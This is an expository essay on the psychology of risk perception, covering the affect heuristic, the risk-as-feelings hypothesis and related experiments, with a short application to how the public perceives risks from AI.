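# Risk as Feelings and the Weak Fear of Abstract, Statistical Hazards

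## Two responses to danger: calculation and feeling

Risk perception is the field of psychology that studies how people judge danger and what they do about it. Researchers distinguish two responses. People can estimate a danger by asking how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. They can also feel it, as fear, worry or a faint sense that something is bad. Usually the two agree, as when a person who thinks a bridge is unsafe also feels nervous crossing it. Sometimes they differ, as when a passenger knows that the flight is safe but still feels afraid, or when the public accepts a grave forecast without worrying.

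Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, tried to explain why most citizens and officials were much less concerned about global warming than climate scientists were. Scientists increasingly agreed that the risks were serious, and some had testified before Congress and written for the popular press to say so. Weber attributed the difference to feeling, because the danger reached the public as statistics about a distant future, and such statistics rarely frighten anyone.

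Weber cited a Gallup report, Dunlap and Saad's *Only One in Four Americans Are Anxious About the Environment* (2001), as evidence of the public's calm. Gallup had interviewed 1,060 American adults by telephone that March and read them a list of 13 environmental problems. A third (33%) said they worried "a great deal" about global warming, against 64% for polluted drinking water, and only acid rain ranked lower. Disbelief does not explain the low figure, because another Gallup article on the same poll reported that most Americans thought the effects of warming had begun or would begin in their lifetimes, and that most blamed human activity. But barely a third expected a serious threat to their own way of life. This complicates Weber's puzzle a little, because people who foresee no serious threat to themselves have less to fear, and some of the calm may have reflected a low estimate of the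 danger. Weber had no comparable poll to show the scientists' alarm, only the conduct of those who spoke out.

### Hazard, risk and expected loss

A hazard is anything that can do harm, such as a river that floods or a reactor that might leak. Risk also includes the chance that the harm will happen. According to *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, most quantitative measures of risk combine how undesirable a hazard is and how probable it is into a single number. The simplest is the expected loss, which is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

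If a dam has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a collapse that would kill 10,000 people, the expected loss is 10,000 × 1/1,000, or 10 deaths a year. A stretch of road where ten people die every year has the same expected loss. But the dam, on average, kills nobody in 999 years out of 1,000 and destroys a town in the remaining year.

Many people would refuse to call these two hazards equal, even if they understood the arithmetic. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, list features of a hazard that matter to people but that statistical summaries leave out: whether those at risk chose it, whether they can control it, how familiar it is, how soon the harm comes, whether it threatens future generations, and whether the people who bear the risk also get the benefits. They also point out that an average can seem odd to the people it describes. By one calculation, a single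 takeoff or landing in an airliner shortens a passenger's life expectancy by 15 minutes, although almost all passengers lose nothing and a very few lose decades.

Experts estimate these probabilities in different ways. For car accidents, they have long records of deaths. For alcohol and tobacco, they need epidemiological studies to separate the harm from other causes of illness. For nuclear power in 1980, accidents were too rare to count, so engineers drew fault trees, diagrams that trace which combinations of failures would lead to an accident, and calculated its probability from those of the individual failures. Slovic and colleagues stress that choosing which branches to include in the tree is a judgement. They quote John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, who thought the safety analysis so likely to contain a serious mistake that the tiny accident probability it produced meant very little.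 Calculation can go wrong too, so a gap between public fear and an expert's estimate does not by itself show which is wrong.

A statistical hazard is a danger that people can detect through rates, measurements or models, but not through events they can witness and trace to it. Smoking is one for most smokers. They can watch a friend die of lung cancer, but only the rates establish that cigarettes cause the disease. Global warming was another for most Americans in 2001.

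### Affect, emotion and mood

Affect is the mildest of the feelings that bear on risk. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005) call it a "faint whisper of emotion", a quick sense that something is good or bad, which may never reach consciousness. They ask readers to notice their reactions to the words *treasure* and *hate*. Neither word is likely to frighten or delight them, but each still feels slightly good or bad.

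An emotion such as fear is stronger than a mood and has a particular object. A driver whose car starts to slide on ice is afraid of the slide, feels that fear in the body and stamps on the brake, which is often the wrong thing to do. A mood such as gloom can last all day without being about anything in particular.

Moods affect decisions about risk. In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues describe experiments in which the psychologist Alice Isen and her collaborators cheered participants up, for instance by giving them a small bag of candy. The cheerful participants tended to be more optimistic about their chances in a lottery, but they were much less willing to gamble than participants who had received nothing. Isen's explanation was that they did not want a loss to spoil their good mood.

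That explanation relies on a feeling the participants did not yet have. They expected to be disappointed if they lost, and they chose to avoid that. Loewenstein and colleagues call this an anticipated emotion, one that a person expects to feel later, once the outcome is known. A traveller who buys luggage insurance because she would feel foolish without it if her bag were lost is acting on anticipated regret, though she may be calm when she buys it. An anticipatory emotion is one that a person feels now about something that may happen. A patient whose mouth is dry and heart is racing while he waits for a biopsy result is feeling an anticipatory emotion.

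Standard theories of choice could account for anticipated emotions. They treated regret, for example, as one more bad consequence that the chooser can weigh by its probability. But they treated feelings at the moment of choice, such as a patient's dread, as a by-product with no part in the decision. Loewenstein and colleagues challenged this view with the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, which holds that fear has causes of its own, can diverge from judged risk, and often decides what people do when the two diverge.

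Visceral fear is anticipatory emotion strong enough that a person feels it in the body or is driven to act. Gallup's question measured stated concern, not visceral fear. A respondent who says "a great deal" may be losing sleep or may simply think the problem deserves attention, and the poll records the same answer for both.

### Association and rules

Feeling and calculation draw on different kinds of thinking, which the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman named associative and rule-based processing.

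Associative processing links things that resemble each other or that occurred together. Weber gives the example of food poisoning: a person who falls ill after a meal comes to dislike the food they ate, and foods that taste like it, without any reasoning. The process is quick and automatic, and it draws on experience. Rule-based processing applies an explicit procedure, such as a law of logic or the probability calculus. It is slow and takes effort, and people have to learn the rules and notice when a situation calls for one. Calculating the expected deaths from a flood by multiplying 10,000 deaths by 1/1,000 is rule-based processing, and the calculation does not resemble a flood.

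Learning the rule does not remove the association. Loewenstein and colleagues repeat one of Sloman's examples, the remark that a whale is "technically" a mammal. The speaker knows the classification but adds "technically" because a whale still looks like a fish. Associations also affect how people judge risks. Paul Windschitl and Weber found that associations from the surrounding context shifted people's sense of how likely an event was, even when credible experts had supplied a numerical probability. Weber also notes a study by Marwan Sinaceur and Chip Heath, which found that reports of "mad cow disease" cause more fear than reports that use the scientific names for the same illness.

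Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2003) saw a good deal of rationality in the associations as well as in the rules. For this reason, when they adopted a similar division from the psychologist Seymour Epstein in *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings*, they renamed his "rational system" the "analytic" one. People used gut feeling to avoid dangerous animals long before anyone had a theory of probability. Psychologists disagree about whether the mind contains two separate systems, but the two kinds of thinking can be contrasted either way.

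### How people rate hazards

If feelings respond to things that expected loss leaves out, it would help to know what those things are. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that, besides treating risk as an expected value, researchers can define it in terms of events and their perceived consequences, and measure that perception with rating scales. The founding study of this psychometric approach is *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues.

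Their participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Each considered 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some judged how risky each one was and others how beneficial, giving the lowest item a 10 and scoring the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as much. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable at its present level. Last came nine seven-point scales, one for each of nine characteristics of a risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with wording as close to the original as they could manage:

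| Characteristic | A rating of 1 | A rating of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary |
| Timing of the harm | immediate | delayed |
| Knowledge among the people exposed | known precisely | not known |
| Knowledge in science | known precisely | not known |
| Control by skill or diligence | uncontrollable | controllable |
| Newness | new | old |
| Scale of a single event | kills people one at a time | kills large numbers at once |
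| Dread | people can think about it fairly calmly | people dread it at the level of a gut reaction |
| Severity | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal |

Many of these ratings rise and fall together. Hazards that people rate as new, for example, also tend to get high ratings for delayed harm and for gaps in scientific knowledge. Factor analysis, a statistical method, finds such correlations and replaces the correlated scales with fewer underlying dimensions, and two were enough here. The dread factor runs from hazards that seem controllable and limited to those that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. The unknown factor runs from old, visible, well-understood hazards to new ones whose harm people cannot observe and may not suffer until years later.

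Slovic later published a larger map in *Perception of risk* (1987), placing 81 hazards by their ratings on 15 characteristics. Fallout from nuclear weapons, reactor accidents and nerve gas score high on dread. Chemical hazards, radiation and DNA technology score high on the unknown factor. The map helps explain differences that expected loss cannot. Medical X-rays and nuclear power both expose people to radiation, but people associate only nuclear power with bombs and mass death. In the ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected, nuclear power averaged 64 for risk and X-rays 20. Motor vehicles, which kill far more people every year than nuclear power, averaged 50.

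Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans online in 2013 and found almost the same rank order of risks as in 1978, with the same two underlying factors, dread and the unknown. The factors are not fixed, however, since dread had more influence than before, and involuntariness, which had been part of the unknown factor in 1978, now contributed strongly to dread. Both samples were also American and rather unusual. McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic (1995) had already extended the approach from human health to ecological risks.

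The dread scale, however, asks whether *people* dread a hazard or have learned to live with it. A participant can therefore give nuclear power a 7 without feeling anything. The ratings describe a hazard's emotional reputation and do not by themselves show that participants feel afraid.

Still, the map suggests why a statistical hazard might not stir much feeling. Delay and invisibility raise a hazard's score on the unknown factor, but the early studies found that dread had the most influence on how risky the public thought a hazard was. A hazard can be invisible and slow without being dreaded. Weber thought this was true of gradual warming, since people could imagine adapting to it or moving somewhere cooler.

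AI catastrophe, meaning very large-scale harm from advanced AI up to human extinction, is hard to classify, and people who disagree about it can both appeal to this research. Some critics call the fear of it an overreaction to a novel and dreaded hazard, much like the fear of nuclear power. The hazard is new, and people describe it as uncontrollable and catastrophic. Others argue that people usually fear abstract hazards too little, and that they will underreact to a danger presented through forecasts and arguments, as they did to global warming. Researchers have begun to apply rating scales of this kind to AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how academic AI experts and the general public see its risks and benefits. Such ratings can measure how threatening AI seems to each group, but not how dangerous it is.

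## The affect heuristic: how a good or bad feeling stands in for a risk estimate

The 1978 Oregon study found that the more beneficial people thought an activity was, the less risky they tended to think it. In this and later studies, people rated smoking, alcoholic drinks and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit.

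Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argued that risk and benefit should tend to rise together in the world, the opposite of the pattern in people's judgments. Very beneficial activities can be dangerous or safe, but useless ones are rarely very dangerous because societies ban those that are. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and cigarettes are an exception. But people's judgments would be puzzling even without a positive correlation in the world. How well a car gets someone to work and how likely it is to crash are separate facts, and a person who judges them separately has little reason to rate one lower because the other is high.

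In an earlier study, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic (1994) found that people who liked an activity tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, while people who disliked it did the opposite.

### From images to judgements

Finucane and colleagues proposed that people first feel liking or dislike for something, then judge both its risks and its benefits from that feeling. Suppose a pollster asks a man how risky nuclear power is. The phrase brings images to mind, perhaps Chernobyl, a mushroom cloud and a brightly lit city. Experience has attached a good or bad feeling to each image, which psychologists call an affective tag, and these tags can influence him without his noticing. Together they form his overall impression of nuclear power. If the impression is bad, he answers that the risk is high. When the pollster then asks about benefits, he relies on the same impression because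 it is still the easiest thing to consult, and answers that they are low. He gives both answers without thinking about accident rates or electricity output. This is the affect heuristic, a heuristic being a mental short cut that saves effort and usually works well enough.

Researchers can measure the good or bad feelings attached to a word. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) describes a method in which people write down the first few thoughts the word brings up, then rate each from −2 to +2. One respondent's ratings totalled 10 for San Diego (whose good beaches and zoo came to mind) and 1 for Denver (whose busy airport did). In one study, totals like these predicted where people went on holiday over the next 18 months.

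Finucane and colleagues also considered a more mundane explanation for the correlation. When people rate how beneficial something is, they may subtract its risks, and when they rate how risky it is, they may subtract its benefits. They would then be giving the same net judgement twice, and the two ratings would be negatively correlated even if feelings played no part.

### Hurried students and one-sided texts

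Hurrying people should strengthen the correlation if they rely on a quick impression, but not if they subtract deliberately. Finucane and colleagues tested this on 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia, who rated 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, for their risk and benefit to Australian society. For 28 of the students, a clock ran down in 5.2 seconds for each item, and then the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

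Across the 23 items, average risk and average benefit correlated at −0.80 for the hurried students and −0.75 for the rest, which is hardly a difference. The researchers also calculated a correlation for each student, leaving out two extreme items. These correlations averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that approached but did not reach statistical significance.

The clearest result came from comparing different students' ratings of alcoholic drinks. Under time pressure, students who saw more benefit in the drinks saw much less risk (r = −0.71), while unhurried students showed no such relation (r = 0.07). Averaged over all the items, this correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. Slovic and colleagues later wrote that the inverse relationship "increased greatly" under time pressure, which fits the item-by-item comparison but not the others.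 The groups were small and the pressure was mild. Judging by their total times, the hurried students took about 4.4 seconds per rating and the others about 5.5.

The other experiment was designed to change the impression itself. Students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. (The paper's method section reports 213 students, but its four groups add up to 219.) Each text dealt only with risk or only with benefit. One group read that nuclear power had a good safety record, that federal regulators worked at every plant, and that even the accident at Three Mile Island had harmed nobody's health. Their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text contained no information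 about benefits.

The other groups read that the risk was high, that the benefit was high or that the benefit was low. Three technologies and four kinds of text made 12 cases, and in ten of them the judgement that the text did not address moved in the predicted direction. The results for individual students were much less consistent. Only half of the texts shifted the judgement they were about in the intended direction. Where they did, the other judgement moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. Predicted shifts were therefore about twice as common as opposite ones, which supports the heuristic but hardly suggests that every student was using it.

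### The replication

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with the original texts and 1,552 people, half of them in the United States and half in Britain. They correlated the shifts in the two judgements across the 12 cases, as the original researchers had done. The original correlation was −0.74 by their account, and they obtained −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. Figures like these look stronger than they are, because each correlation rests on 12 group results and gives little idea of how consistently any one person responds. The average changes on the ten-point scale are more informative:

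| What the text claimed | Predicted effect on the other judgement | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The exception was the low-benefit texts, which persuaded people that the technologies were less beneficial but did not make them seem riskier. The original study contained a hint of this, since both of its failures among the 12 cases came from low-benefit texts.

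Efendic and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. News of a low benefit may not feel bad enough to change the impression, since few people will be upset to read that natural gas cannot replace electricity for lighting. People may also pay attention to any news about risk but only to good news about benefits. Or they may know that useless technologies are seldom dangerous, and this knowledge may offset the worse impression. The experiment cannot decide between these explanations. The first is the easiest to reconcile with the heuristic, but it makes the heuristic harder to refute, because a defender can always attribute a failed prediction to a text that did not stir enough feeling.

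The replication is strong evidence that information about risk changes judged benefit, but it does not show why. People who take "beneficial" to mean "beneficial on balance" should rate something as more beneficial when they learn that its risk is low, whatever they feel about it, so the net-judgement explanation is still possible. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that neither they nor the original researchers showed that the effect worked through affect. They add that participants may understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

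### Is it a feeling at all?

Sjöberg (2006), in *Will the Real Meaning of Affect Please Stand Up?*, objected to how the word "affect" was used. In ordinary language and most of psychology, it means emotion. He thought the evidence that affect in that sense plays a role in risk perception was weak, and that how severe people expected the consequences to be mattered more. Judging that a reactor accident would be severe is not an emotion, though it may cause one. Similarly, a person who rates nuclear power as "bad" on a scale has expressed an attitude and may be calm.

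Defenders of the heuristic can fairly reply that they defined affect as a sense of goodness or badness and never claimed that their participants were frightened. Slovic and colleagues compare the heuristic to the "attitude heuristic" of the psychologist Anthony Pratkanis, who defined an attitude as a person's evaluation of an object of thought. But if affect is little more than evaluation, the experiments show that people's overall view of a technology shapes what they think of its risks, and they are not evidence about fear. The risk-as-feelings hypothesis claims that fear can diverge from judgement, and that claim needs its own evidence. Sjöberg's point about severity seems weaker, because severity alone does not explain why a text about safety should make nuclear power seem more useful.

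A related worry is that Finucane and colleagues' finding is only the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises ratings of particular qualities. In one experiment, participants judged students more honest if they were smiling in their photographs. Finucane and colleagues accept that their finding is similar.

Questionnaires might themselves create the link between high risk and low benefit ratings, because people who have just called nuclear power risky may call it useless to be consistent. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) tested this with 575 Swedish adults and a list of 64 activities. Some participants rated only risk, some only benefit and some both. The correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.85 when the same people gave both ratings and −0.86 when different people did, so a wish to be consistent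 cannot explain it.

Some of the correlation between risk and benefit ratings must be plain accuracy, because the activities Skagerlund and colleagues listed ranged from taking ecstasy and shoplifting to reading and drinking water. A person with no feelings about any of these would still correctly rate ecstasy as riskier and less beneficial than water. A follow-up with 41 students gives some reason to think that accuracy doesn't explain all of the correlation. Students who were better at resisting tempting wrong answers on a short reasoning test had weaker correlations between their own risk and benefit ratings, even after the researchers adjusted for general intelligence. If the correlation came only from knowing the facts, careful reasoners should have shown it at least as strongly. But the sample was very small, and the adjusted result was only just significant (p = 0.043).

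The remaining halo objection is closer to a cautious version of the affect heuristic than to a rival theory. Both hold that an overall impression influences particular judgements, and the affect heuristic adds that the impression is a feeling. Testing this addition requires changing the feeling without changing the facts. Carmen Keller and colleagues came close in 2006, when they found that photographs of houses in flooded regions raised people's judgements of risk. But photographs also make a flood easier to call to mind, and Efendić later found that ease of recall influenced risk judgements more than affect did. It is plausible that the impression is a feeling, but these experiments do not establish it.

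### Hazards without a tag and tools that people like

If people judge a danger by the impression it leaves, they have no basis for judging a hazard that brings no good or bad image to mind. A number does not necessarily provide one. The psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine they were music students buying a second-hand dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay far more for the larger one, but among people who saw only one, those who saw the smaller one offered more. Without a comparison, hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but a torn cover is obviously bad.

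People may give little weight to a death rate per million, or to an expert's probability of human extinction, even when they accept the figure and can repeat it correctly. This can happen because the figure evokes no feeling of danger, rather than because they have concluded that the danger is small.

People may also judge a hazard by the wrong feeling when it is paired with something pleasant. Slovic and colleagues suspect that cigarette advertising works this way. Images of cowboys and waterfalls make people feel better about smoking, which probably lowers their estimate of its risk, and a health warning that supplies only facts does little to counter the effect.

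Research on AI offers a little support for the idea that abstract hazards lack an emotional tag. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, a 2026 study of 139 students in computer science, data science and other subjects, found that they were much more concerned about concrete, explicitly stated risks of AI than about abstract ones or ones embedded in a scenario. But stating a risk outright may matter as much as making it concrete.

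The affect heuristic predicts that people will judge a technology to be low-risk if they find it useful every day. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters has many small good experiences with it, and experiments by Robert Zajonc and others suggest that repeated exposure can be enough to create liking. As the user's impression improves, judged risk should fall even for risks unrelated to drafting letters, so AI catastrophe might seem less likely because the chatbot is helpful. But the effect depends on what people picture when they think of AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* cites a British survey in which a quarter of respondents associated AI mainly with robots, and good feelings about a chatbot may not extend to robots.

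Familiarity could also have the opposite effect. Yoav Ganzach found in 2000 that financial analysts judged unfamiliar stocks by a general attitude, expecting a high return and a low risk if a stock seemed good. For familiar stocks, their ratings of risk and return rose together, presumably because they knew enough about these companies to judge the two separately. Daily use of AI may likewise improve people's impression of it while making them rely on that impression less.

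### Perceived risks and benefits of AI

Testing the prediction about useful tools requires separate survey questions about risk and benefit. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey of Americans, included a single question about whether the benefits of AI's further development outweigh its risks. The answers are net judgements, so they cannot be used to tell whether people who see more benefit also see less risk.

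*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* collected separate ratings of risk and benefit. Its 1,100 German participants each rated 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do in the next decade. Statements rated riskier tended to be rated less beneficial. Together, the two ratings accounted for 96% of the variation in how positive or negative the statements seemed, and benefit counted for more than risk. The perceived likelihood of a development was not significantly related to how good or bad people thought it was.

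The affect heuristic predicts these results, but they are weak evidence for it. The researchers treated the overall evaluation as the result of perceived risk and benefit, whereas in the affect heuristic it is their cause, and the correlations fit both accounts. The statements also ranged from AI raising living standards to AI perceiving humans as a threat, so some of the negative correlation reflects sensible judgment, as it did with ecstasy and water. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) makes the related point that general ratings of risk do not show what people are basing them on.

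Comparisons between people test the prediction more directly, and they give it mixed support. *LLMs for health* (2026) found that people who had used AI chatbots saw more benefit in consulting them about health than people who had not. The heuristic also predicts that users would see less risk, but the study reports differences in perceived risk only by other factors, such as education and political orientation.

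Other evidence fits the affect heuristic better. A 2024 review found that familiarity and trust were associated with lower perceived risk for AI systems built for specific tasks. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) suggests that regular users of chatbots may see less risk because they have learned what such systems can and cannot do. But that would be an effect of knowledge and would not require the heuristic. The same study also found no link between people's knowledge of AI and how risky they considered its use in medical decisions, which makes the suggestion harder to accept.

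*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), the largest of the recent surveys, only partly fits the heuristic. Among the 10,294 Chinese adults surveyed, those who believed that automated systems are well-intentioned saw more benefit in AI and less risk, as the heuristic would imply. But people who were generally willing to trust such systems saw both more benefit and more risk. In some contexts, people who perceived more risk were also more willing to adopt AI. The researchers suggest that trusting people engage more with new technology and so learn more about both its benefits and its risks.

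Tang, Ou and Zheng (2025) interviewed 30 users of generative AI for *Between promise and peril* and similarly found that they were aware of its benefits and its near and distant risks at the same time. A single good or bad impression would not easily produce such answers. These users may have come to judge risk and benefit separately, as Ganzach's analysts did with familiar stocks. Or the word "AI" may bring to mind both chatbots and robots, and users may base their answers about benefit on the chatbots and their answers about risk on the robots. Researchers could test these explanations by asking people what they picture, and how they feel about it, before asking them to rate anything.

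## The risk-as-feelings hypothesis: when fear and judgement disagree

Loewenstein and colleagues built the risk-as-feelings hypothesis around cases in which people fear something they believe is harmless, or hardly fear something they believe is dangerous. A woman with agoraphobia, for example, may be unable to leave the house while agreeing that the street outside is safe. The affect heuristic implies that she would judge the street by how it made her feel, and so think it dangerous.

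### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis contains several claims, and some could be true even if others were false. One is that a feeling about a danger can arise without deliberate evaluation. A sudden loud noise frightens people before they know what made it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who traced a short pathway from the thalamus, which first sorts sights and sounds crudely, to the amygdala, which helps organise responses to threat. The pathway bypasses the cortex, where slower analysis takes place. They also mention people who were injected with procaine, a drug that activates the amygdala, and who reported panic that disturbed them because they could see no reason for it.

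Under the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, fear also has causes of its own. It depends on how vividly people can picture a harm, how soon the harm will come and whether evolution has prepared them to fear it. These have little to do with a considered estimate of how likely or how bad the harm is. The hypothesis needs such causes because if fear and judgement depended on the same things in the same way, they would always agree, and nobody would have to measure fear to predict what people do.

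The boldest claim is that when fear and judgement conflict, fear often decides what the person does. Loewenstein and colleagues do not think the two usually conflict. Judgement produces fear, as when a patient reads a bad test result, and feelings alter judgement. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that people who had just read sad newspaper articles estimated a higher risk of death from causes such as floods and disease than people who had read happy ones.

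In the affect heuristic, people use their feelings to judge risk. According to the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, fear can also affect behaviour directly, without changing judgement. Suppose a man who is terrified of spiders looks at one in a locked glass case. The affect heuristic predicts that he will rate the spider as dangerous. Under the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, he could rate it as harmless and still refuse to go near the case. The terms are easy to confuse because some researchers, including Skagerlund and colleagues, use "risk-as-feelings" for judgements of risk based on affect, which is much closer to the affect heuristic.

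### Vividness

Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross illustrated the effect of vividness with two reports of the same death. In one, a man suffers fatal injuries in a car accident. In the other, a lorry rolls onto his car and crushes his skull. The second report is more upsetting, though it gives no reason to think that such accidents are common.

Part of the evidence comes from differences between people. Those who say they form vivid mental images salivate more when they think about their favourite food and are better at raising their heart rate by imagining things. Vivid imagers might differ from other people in many ways, so a training study is more persuasive. Miller and colleagues (1987) taught people to form clearer images, and the training strengthened people's bodily reactions to personal scripts designed to make them angry or afraid.

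The best-known result comes from a 1993 study of flight insurance, in which Eric Johnson and three colleagues asked people how much they would pay for a policy covering death from "any act of terrorism" or for one covering death from "any reason". The second policy covers terrorism and every other cause, so it cannot be worth less. People offered more for the terrorism policy, though Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, describe the difference as slight. The fear-based explanation is that "terrorism" brings a frightening picture to mind and "any reason" does not.

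But people in this study stated prices, not how afraid they were. The word "terrorism" may have reminded them of a cause of death they would otherwise have overlooked, and so raised their estimate of the probability. In that case, their judgement of the probability would explain the prices without any role for fear.

Studies of flood insurance come closer to separating the two. Flood insurance is hard to sell, even with large subsidies. People who have been through a flood, or who know someone who has, are much more likely to buy it. They may simply have learned that floods are more likely than they had thought. However, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues (1978) found that the effect remained after they controlled for how likely people thought a future disaster was. Fear is a natural explanation, but experience could also have taught people how much damage a flood does, or how a claim works,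 and these would be reasons to buy insurance without being afraid.

### Nearness in time

Fear usually grows as a danger approaches, even if the person's estimate of the risk stays the same. Shlomo Breznitz (1971) told volunteers that they would receive a strong electric shock in 3, 6 or 12 minutes. The average heart rate was lower in the 12-minute group than in the other two, which did not differ from each other. Alan Monat (1976) used waits of 1, 3 and 12 minutes. Volunteers who faced longer waits had lower heart rates and lower skin conductance (which rises with sweating), and they reported less anxiety.

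Monat's results are more informative because he asked people how they felt as well as measuring their physical responses, and the two measures agreed. Both experiments used delays of only minutes, so they cannot show how much fear a harm 20 years away will cause. But it would be strange if fear fell between one minute and twelve and then rose again at longer delays.

Loewenstein and colleagues think evolution explains why remote dangers frighten us less than immediate ones, since an animal that feared both equally would not survive long in a hostile environment. This explanation is plausible, but the experimental findings do not depend on it.

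Ned Welch, who co-wrote the 2001 article, tested whether rising fear changes what people do. He offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 refused. When the day came, he let everyone reconsider. Six of the nine volunteers withdrew, and none of the 49 who had refused decided to tell a joke. If students had been changing their minds at random, some of those 49 should have volunteered.

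Another possible explanation comes from Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, who found that as an action approaches, people give more weight to practical considerations and less to whether the action is desirable in general. A volunteer might therefore have withdrawn because he hadn't thought of a joke. Welch's follow-up addressed this by making some students afraid a week in advance, showing half of a new group two minutes of Stanley Kubrick's horror film *The Shining* before their first choice.

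| | No film clip (30 students) | Film clip (32 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average fear about telling the joke, from 0 to 10 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Agreed a week before | 33% | 6% |
| Willing when the time came | 13% | 0% |

Like the approach of the day itself, the clip made students more afraid and less willing. The final difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but few students in either group were still willing by then.

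Rick and Loewenstein call an emotion incidental if its source has nothing to do with the decision, and integral if it comes from thinking about the decision's consequences. Fear from a horror film is incidental to telling a joke. The result is hard to explain with theories in which people only weigh consequences, because the film contained no information about how the class would react. Those theories could still explain it if the film made students expect a colder reception, much as sad newspaper articles affected estimates of risk.

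### Evolutionary preparedness

Humans and other animals seem to acquire some fears much more easily than others. Cage-reared rats that have never met a cat show signs of fear at the smell of cat fur. Other fears need a little learning. Susan Mineka and her colleagues found that laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys initially showed no fear of snakes, but became afraid almost at once after watching a wild-reared monkey react to a snake with fear.

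The researchers then used video to test whether monkeys could learn to fear any object in this way. Some laboratory monkeys watched a recording of another monkey that appeared to be frightened of a snake. Others watched the same monkey apparently react in the same way to a flower. The first group became afraid of snakes, but the second did not become afraid of flowers. Since the filmed monkey's fear looked similar in both recordings, the observers must have been more ready to learn a fear of snakes than a fear of flowers.

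Arne Öhman reported a similar result in people, who acquired conditioned fear responses more readily to pictures of snakes and spiders than to flowers and mushrooms. The human evidence is less clear than the monkey evidence, and in 1987 Richard McNally questioned how well it supported preparedness.

If preparedness is real, people will tend to feel little fear of dangers their ancestors never met. Loewenstein and colleagues give guns, hamburgers, cars and smoking as examples. Guns may not belong on this list, since Isabelle Blanchette found in 2006 that people could pick out pictures of modern threats such as guns as quickly as pictures of snakes. Her result suggests that experience can make a modern object draw attention somewhat as a snake does, though noticing something quickly is not the same as fearing it. Preparedness makes certain fears easy to learn but does not prevent people from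 learning others, such as the common fear of the dentist's drill.

Fears can also last after people have learned that they are groundless. An animal that has learned that a tone precedes a shock will stop reacting if it hears the tone many times without the shock. But the fear can later return by itself or after a single new shock. Loewenstein and colleagues take this to mean that the cortex suppresses the reaction without erasing the association. So a person's estimate of a danger can change in a minute while the fear takes much longer to follow. Loewenstein and colleagues also suspect that people may accept evidence of a new danger well before they begin to fear it.

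### Does fear decide what people do?

None of this shows that people act on fear when it conflicts with their judgement. An ideal test would measure how afraid people are of something, how dangerous they think it is and what they do about it, to identify people who act on their fear and against their judgement. People with phobias fit this description, but most people do not have a phobia.

Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine that they were in a taxi and realised that the driver was drunk. Their only options were to stay in the taxi or walk five miles. On scales from 0 to 5, the students expected to be more worried than the average student at their university (3.71 against 3.16), and more likely to get out (2.93 against 2.39). Students who saw a larger gap between their own worry and the average student's also tended to see a larger gap in the likelihood of getting out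 (r = 0.58).

This is weak evidence that worry determines what people do. The students were predicting their behaviour, and they weren't asked how likely a crash was. A student who thought a crash more likely than others did would expect both to worry more and to get out, and in that case judgement would explain both. The correlation shows that students who expected to worry more also expected to be more cautious, which is consistent with every rival theory.

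Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman (1995) gave people choices between riskier and safer options, and found that generally anxious people preferred the safer ones. But when the same people chose for someone else, their anxiety made no difference. If anxious people were cautious because they thought the risks were high, they should have been cautious for others too. It seems more likely that they were avoiding a feeling that another person's risk did not give them.

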